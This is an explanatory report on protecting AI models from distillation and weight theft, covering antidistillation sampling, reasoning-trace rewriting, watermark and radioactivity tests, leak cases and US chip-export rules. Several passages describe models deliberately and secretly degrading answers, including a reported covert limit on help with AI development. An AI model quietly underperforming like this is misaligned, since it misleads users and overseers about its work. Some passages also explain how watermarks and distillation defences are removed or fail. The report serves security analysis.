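Hiding the reasoning withholds information. Antidistillation sampling leaves it visible and changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced the method. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in:

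1. The provider chooses a task, such as mathematics, and calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at that task.
2. It saves a second copy of the proxy with that change.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies calculate a probability for every candidate.
4. The provider raises the teacher's chance of writing tokens that the worsened copy finds more probable than the original does.

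Training on a token makes it more probable, so training a student on tokens that the worsened proxy favours will tend to push the student in the harmful direction too.

Let p_T be the teacher's probability for a candidate token and p_θ the proxy's, where θ stands for the proxy's weights. Let g be the direction in which changing those weights increases the proxy's errors fastest, and ε a very small number. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

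exp( log p_T / τ + λ · Δ ), where Δ = (log p_θ₊εg − log p_θ) / ε.

Here τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens are equally probable at a temperature of 1, and λ · Δ is 0.7 for one and 0 for the other. Since e^0.7 is about 2, the teacher will write the harmful token about twice as often as the harmless one. The defence adds little computing, because each token needs only two passes through a small model.

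Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its text made the student worse than it had been before. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's own score fell to 20%.

Customers would still lose a lot of accuracy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) puts the trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student in return for a 20% loss for the teacher. Few customers would accept that when a competitor sells a model without the defence.

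Accuracy also doesn't capture all the ways a defense can make replies worse, because a reply can reach the right answer through text that is hard to read. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure how fluent and usable the reasoning is with the defense applied.

### Rewriting the reasoning

Newer methods are meant to avoid this trade-off by changing the reasoning after the teacher has written it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, gave each reasoning trace to a second language model, which rewrote it to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. To find instructions for the rewriting model, they had another model propose candidates, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces and kept the instructions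 that lowered the students' performance most.

The best version reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. More capable students lost more accuracy, which is encouraging for providers because the laboratories they worry about start with capable models. Jiang's rewording probably failed because it was meant to preserve everything in the reply, including what a student could learn from it.

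The method probably harms users more than the teacher's accuracy suggests. Someone who reads the steps to check an answer, or to learn how to reach it, gets an explanation designed to teach badly. The method also needs a visible trace, and the main providers already hide theirs.

Other researchers have tried gentler changes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removes the model's asides to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. Ma and colleagues consider that this preserves the meaning better but gives only weak protection. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the few parts of a trace that matter most to a student model, to make the defence harder to notice.

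### Defences against a more capable distiller

Most of these experiments assume that the distiller sends each prompt once, trains on every reply unchanged and then stops. Libon and colleagues argue that any claim of protection should specify how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has and which API features it can use. Modest changes to these assumptions reversed their conclusion about antidistillation sampling.

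Real laboratories also keep training a student model after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that summarised reasoning and mild antidistillation sampling both lost most of their protective effect after the student underwent reinforcement learning. They tested only mathematics, on students with at most three billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a leading laboratory's models or for agents.

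If it holds, stolen weights are somewhat less useful for distillation, because an API customer who does enough further training can make up for much of the missing reasoning.

### Altering replies only for suspects

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that providers subtly alter replies only for accounts they suspect, which spares most customers. The agencies report no test of whether this works, and they warn that the accused companies check the quality of the replies they collect for signs of such defences. Jiang's results suggest that inserting occasional mistakes would achieve little, though a provider could alter a suspect's replies much more heavily than it could alter everyone's.

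Many of the flagged accounts may belong to innocent users. If the provider banned these users, they would at least know and could appeal, but if it secretly made their answers worse, they might rely on those answers for months.

In June 2026, the documentation for Anthropic's new Fable 5 model revealed that the model would quietly give weaker help with some kinds of AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers objected within hours, although Anthropic expected the limit to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The company apologised the next day and made the limit visible. Flagged requests now go openly to the weaker Opus 4.8.

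That limit covered requests for help with building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them, not distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original wording, which contrasted the limit with the safeguards against distillation, which were visible from the start.

Anthropic's reason for having preferred secrecy is still relevant to the agencies' recommendation. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. The same reasoning applies to altered replies, which work best when distillers don't know about them. A provider that follows the agencies' advice would have to either hide the alterations from its customers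 or tell distillers what to look for.

Anthropic has already used at least one undisclosed measure of this kind. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that the API added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions.

### Watermarks in a student's training data

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers can't see but the provider can detect with a secret key. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and a random number normally decides between them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method that uses the key and the previous few words instead. Each choice still looks random, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage contains more of the expected choices than chance would produce.

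Anthropic is adding the watermark to comply with European Union rules on AI-generated text, not to catch distillers. The pattern doesn't identify the customer. It is weak in short passages and in code, where few words are interchangeable, and a complete rewrite removes it.

A watermark can pass from the training data to the student. Sander and colleagues called this "radioactivity" in 2024 and designed a test for it. *TextSeal* (2026) and *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describe the test. For each position in a watermarked text, the provider gives the suspected student the preceding text, records the student's most probable next token, and uses the watermark key to check that prediction.

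In one common type of watermark, the key divides the vocabulary at each position into a favoured "green" list and the rest. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a model that has never seen the watermark should predict green tokens about that often. For n predictions, of which a share S are green, the test calculates

z = (S − γ) / √( γ(1 − γ) / n ).

If half the vocabulary is green and 52% of a model's 10,000 predictions are green, then z = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. A model that had never trained on watermarked text would score that high only about once in 30,000 tests. With 100 predictions, the same 52% would give z = 0.4, which such a model would reach by chance in about one test in three. The provider must count each repeated phrase only once, because a student may copy a green word from earlier in the text.

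This test works best on a student with published weights, since the provider can then feed it any text and read its predictions. It also works best with the text the student trained on, which the provider may have in its records of suspicious accounts.

Ma and colleagues tested a different kind of mark, which the provider can detect using only ordinary conversation with the student. Their second model rewrites the teacher's reasoning so that it associates a trigger with an arbitrary target. The provider later gives the student the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. A few questions were enough to identify marked students, with almost no false alarms.

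*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes student models that learned only from a teacher's scores on their own attempts, without seeing the teacher's answers. The students still picked up a detectable mark in how they wrote answers and solved problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, though training aimed at removing it weakened it more. This could help detect laboratories that use another company's model as a grader, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

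A positive test shows that the student trained on marked text, but not how the laboratory got that text. If every Claude reply carries the same watermark, people will post marked text online, and models trained on web pages may learn from some of it. A mark that the provider puts only in replies to suspected distillers would be much stronger evidence of distillation.

### Resemblance to a teacher

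Without a watermark, investigators can only compare the student's outputs with the possible teacher's. One way is to ask several candidate teachers the same questions, train a classifier to tell their replies apart, and give it the student's replies. If it assigns most of them to Claude, the student writes more like Claude than like the other candidates. But a classifier with no "none of these" option will assign the replies to some candidate even if none of them taught the student.

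The false alarm rate therefore has to be measured on models that were never distilled from the candidates. As with accounts, most accusations can be wrong when distillers are rare. If one model in ten was distilled from Claude, and a test flags 90% of those models and 20% of the others, two-thirds of its accusations will be wrong. Outsiders can rarely measure the false alarm rate, because they don't know for certain what each model was trained on.

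A model can resemble a well-known one even if its developer never queried that model, because public text already contains so much model output. WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Khilar used, is free to download, as are reasoning datasets such as the one Guha and colleagues built. People also post model-written articles, code and chat transcripts online. A student model trained on such text could learn phrases that Claude often uses, or even learn to call itself Claude.

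A student model may also inherit some of Claude's habits indirectly, if its laboratory distilled an open model whose developer had distilled Claude. Some habits are common to many models, so they can't identify a particular teacher. Anthropic notes, for example, that AI models in general overuse the word "quietly".

Similarity between the student and the teacher is mainly useful for deciding which models to investigate. The evidence of distillation would be more convincing if the student repeated something unusual that the teacher had never written in public, such as a planted association or a private test answer.

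### Protections that remain after theft

Most of these defences disappear when someone runs stolen weights with their own software. The table shows where each one operates.

| Measure | Where it operates | Effect on someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or summarised reasoning, preserved thinking | Provider's API | None |
| Antidistillation sampling | Software that picks each token | None |
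| Rewritten reasoning, with or without a mark | A second model | None |
| Altered replies for suspects | Provider's API | None |
| Claude's text watermark | Software that picks each token | None |
| Mark spread through grades | Changes to the scores | None |
| Final layer trained to resist distillation | Weights | Remains unless the holder retrains the model |
| Watermark trained into the model | Weights | Remains at first and may survive some retraining |
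| Comparison of outputs | Finished student | Still possible |

DOGe, for example, builds resistance into the weights by retraining the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's text is harder to learn from. Ma and colleagues found that this text is sometimes unnatural, and the developer can't adjust the strength of the protection without retraining. A developer would probably also keep an unprotected copy for its own work, and a thief might take that copy.

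A watermark in the weights is more practical because it doesn't have to make the text worse. *OpenMarkX* (2025) trains a model to produce watermarked text by itself, so the mark still appears when somebody else runs the model. The detector wrongly flagged 1.06% of human-written texts, 1.28% of texts from the same model without the watermark and 0.82% of texts from another model. One flagged text would be weak evidence, but a developer could test hundreds. If 30 of 100 independent texts were flagged when about one would be expected by chance, the developer would have good reason to suspect that they came from the marked model.

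Finding the mark in a student would be harder. After a theft, the developer has no record of the prompts or replies in the corpus, so it can't run the radioactivity test on the text the student trained on. It would have to generate its own watermarked text and rely on the student having learned the pattern in general, which would probably give a weaker signal. The thief might also train the student on other data afterwards, or never release it.

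## Indirect evidence: what outsiders can see when weights are run privately

Every request on the API route leaves a record with the provider. On the local route, the developer can notice something only during the theft, and no provider logs what the thief generates afterwards. The other signals are weak, mostly because the job is small. A 100-megawatt data centre could generate the medium reference corpus in about 14 hours, even from a teacher ten times as costly to run as DeepSeek-R1. As of December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so there is no track record of how often such thefts are discovered.

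### Noticing the theft

A thief has to copy the weights out of the developer's systems, and a transfer of several terabytes is hard to hide. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, three terabytes take nearly seven hours to copy. A developer can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, as Anthropic has done since May 2025. At 20 megabits per second, the same copy would take two weeks. The replies in the medium corpus would also total more than a terabyte of text, but the service would send them as 150 million ordinary replies.

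A company may discover a break-in without telling the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked, though not the models themselves. OpenAI told its staff and board, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. The lack of any confirmed theft of weights is therefore only modest evidence that none has happened.

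Employees are harder to catch than hackers because they have permission to open the files. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account, most of them between May 2022 and May 2023. Google discovered most of the copying at the end of 2023, after learning that Ding had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. An employee copying a whole model would be more likely to set off an alarm, because a weights file is far larger than documents.

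### The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu

The closest real cases are leaks in which someone posted the weights publicly. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept spreading. Within days programmers had a version running on laptops, and others soon published models they had fine-tuned from LLaMA.

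The leaker advertised this leak, so Meta didn't need to detect it. Outsiders know about the later uses because the people involved released their software or models. Someone who downloaded LLaMA and quietly used it to write training data would not appear in any record Meta could consult.

The second case shows that people can recognise a model by how it behaves. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, because it used Mistral's prompt format and did about as well on tests as one of the company's commercial models. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Here too, outsiders know about later use from the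 modified versions that people chose to publish.

At least one break-in has also ended with a company's model on the internet. In October 2022 hackers got into the systems of NovelAI, a small company, and its image generator was soon circulating as a download. In all of these cases, publication revealed the loss, but a laboratory that wanted a private source of training data would have good reason not to publish.

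### Expert assessments of the risk

Most discussion of the risk of weight theft starts from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report calls the weights a developer's crown jewels, because anyone who copies them benefits from everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, has published a summary under the same title. *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways of attacking a developer and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. It also defines five levels of security. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 even a state that has made the developer a priority target.

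Developers don't publish their level on this scale. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly level 3. If that is right, their defences are weakest against states and similarly resourced groups, which are also the thieves most likely to have the chips and engineers to run a leading model.

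RAND followed its first report with a 2025 study of what the US government and developers could do to improve the industry's security. A later RAND study covers the protection of algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model. It draws on discussions with experts, a literature review and an analysis of gaps in current protection. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt, while the companies' own security teams try to improve protection without slowing development.

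These assessments are informed judgement. Nobody can check them against past thefts, since none is on record, and Thiergart presents the figures as a personal estimate. The assessments are much more useful for judging whether an attack would succeed than whether the developer would notice it. A company at level 3 that fails to stop a state may find evidence of the theft a week later or may find none.

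### A small job in a large data centre

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a 100-megawatt data centre could run about 71,000 of them. The table applies that figure to the accelerator-hours calculated earlier for the more expensive teacher. DeepSeek-R1 would need a tenth as much.

| Reference corpus | H100-hours | Electricity | Time if the whole data centre did it |
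|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12,700 | 18 megawatt-hours | 11 minutes |
| Medium | 971,000 | 1,360 megawatt-hours | 14 hours |
| Large | 2.2 million | 3,070 megawatt-hours | 31 hours |

Generating the small corpus takes less electricity than two average American homes use in a year. A cluster of 512 H100s would need 79 days to generate the medium corpus and would draw about 0.7 megawatts, less than 1% of the data centre's load.

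Normal swings in demand can involve almost as many servers as the 64 in the 512-chip cluster. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, its service used 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak, a difference of 51. Electricity records or satellite images might reveal an undeclared data centre, but they can't show that part of a known data centre is running a stolen model.

### What a cloud landlord knows

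A thief without enough chips has to rent them, and the provider then has a customer's name, a payment record, the number of chips, the dates of use and the amount of data transferred in and out. It normally has no record of which model the customer ran. Generating text around the clock isn't distinctive, because any business that serves an open model to the public does it, as do NVIDIA and others when they make lawful training data. Even a very large upload needn't attract attention, because some open models are also very large. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, takes up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

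Rental records are more useful once investigators have a suspect. If a laboratory denies having run a stolen model, the records can show whether it had enough chips in the right months. They can't prove that it ran the model, because it may have used the chips for something else.

The US government had limited knowledge of this rental market until recently. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). American export law controlled where chips went but largely not who used them remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export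 rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 partly closes that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule brings the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is based.

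Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre changes what it uses its chips for after the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the licence requirement for these countries if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

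The rule mainly reveals who owns the customer. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese laboratory that rents through a subsidiary in Singapore should therefore be recorded as a Chinese customer. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already required something similar of companies applying for certain export licences, which must screen customers and list remote users located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

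A licence file can show who uses the chips and how many they use, but not which model they run or why. A laboratory generating a corpus from stolen weights would look the same in the file as one answering customers' questions with its own model.

Many generation jobs are also too small to count as significant. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes around 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, to reach the threshold. The 512-chip cluster totals 8 million. A cluster of 1,350 H100s, which could finish the medium corpus in 30 days with the more expensive teacher, totals 21 million and would need a licence. The count covers a whole data centre and any others linked to it, so a small tenant may still come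 under the rule if its landlord has other Chinese customers.

The rule doesn't cover a thief from a country that isn't under embargo who rents chips at home, or a laboratory that uses Huawei's chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, means that a landlord needs some way to tell one kind of work from another.

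Enforcement is uncertain too. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS has not published its evidence for choosing each of the five countries, and that it is unclear how anyone will measure whether the rule works. Stealing weights is still a crime, but the rule also deleted the US export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the government never enforced.

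The rule could even reduce what outsiders see. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects. If those tenants move their work to data centres inside China, American investigators will have fewer operators to question.

### Buying and moving chips

Trade statistics are a good way to detect very large flows of chips. China's customs records show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records the first place it ships them to, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers arriving through Indonesia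 and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. They put the total visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

By their data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, far more than anyone would need for distillation. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that equals about a million H100s, which together could generate the medium corpus from the costlier teacher in under an hour.

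The same statistics are useless for spotting one job. Sixty-four servers at $400,000 each cost about $26 million, or 0.2% of the $11 billion. A laboratory that already has chips can delay some other work for a few weeks instead of buying more. Purchases might reveal a small group that had never owned accelerators, but such a group would be more likely to rent.

### Insiders and the finished student

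People are probably the best source of information about private use, because an engineer can name the model, while electricity readings and rental contracts don't show which model is running. Running a stolen model takes engineers to adapt the serving software, others to maintain the cluster, and a training team that will want to know why its new data is so good. Some of them will change jobs or fall out with their employer, and may talk. In Ding's case, Google was already asking about some uploads but found most of the copying only after it heard about the investor event. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages or recruit staff, though they may never publish what they learn.

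How many people know depends on the organisation, and a state programme can keep a secret better than a start-up. Insider evidence also tends to arrive late. An employee who speaks out a year after the theft may help a prosecutor, but the student model will already have been in use for months.

If the laboratory releases the student, tests of its origin can suggest which model taught it. They rarely show how the laboratory got the outputs, which it might have bought through an API, taken from a reseller's logs or generated from stolen weights. The developer can check whether its own records explain the resemblance. If the student has clearly learned a great deal from Claude and Anthropic can find no campaign large enough to explain it, theft becomes more plausible, though purchased logs would also explain it.

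Resemblance to a model that the developer had never released would be much stronger evidence, since nobody could have bought those outputs. Developers often use their best models internally before selling them, so a thief could plausibly take one. It would also be much stronger evidence if a student reproduced long stretches of the teacher's reasoning that no customer had ever received. A laboratory could avoid these tests by keeping the student for its own use.

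### After a theft comes to light

Stealing the weights is riskier for a laboratory than running an API campaign, even though these signals are weak. An attempted theft can fail, and a large one may set off alarms before the thief has anything useful. An API campaign carries less risk at each step. When Anthropic bans an account, the laboratory keeps the data it has already collected and can lose little more than the account.

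If a theft were discovered, it would probably also bring a harsher response than a breach of contract. In the United States, economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison for each count. The developer could report a clear crime rather than argue over what customers may do with text they paid for, and other governments might find it easier to support sanctions.

The difference has narrowed because the US government has started to treat distillation through APIs as a security matter. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* describes a White House memo on such distillation and a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and finds that gaps remain. A proven theft of weights might overcome the administration's reluctance to blacklist Chinese AI companies, but no government has yet had to make that decision.

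Even a strong response would come too late to stop the data generation. A provider that catches an API campaign can block the accounts, which stops the collection at least until the traffic moves to new ones, but a developer can't recall stolen weights. With 512 H100s and working software, a thief could generate the small corpus in about a day, possibly before the developer had worked out which files had been copied.
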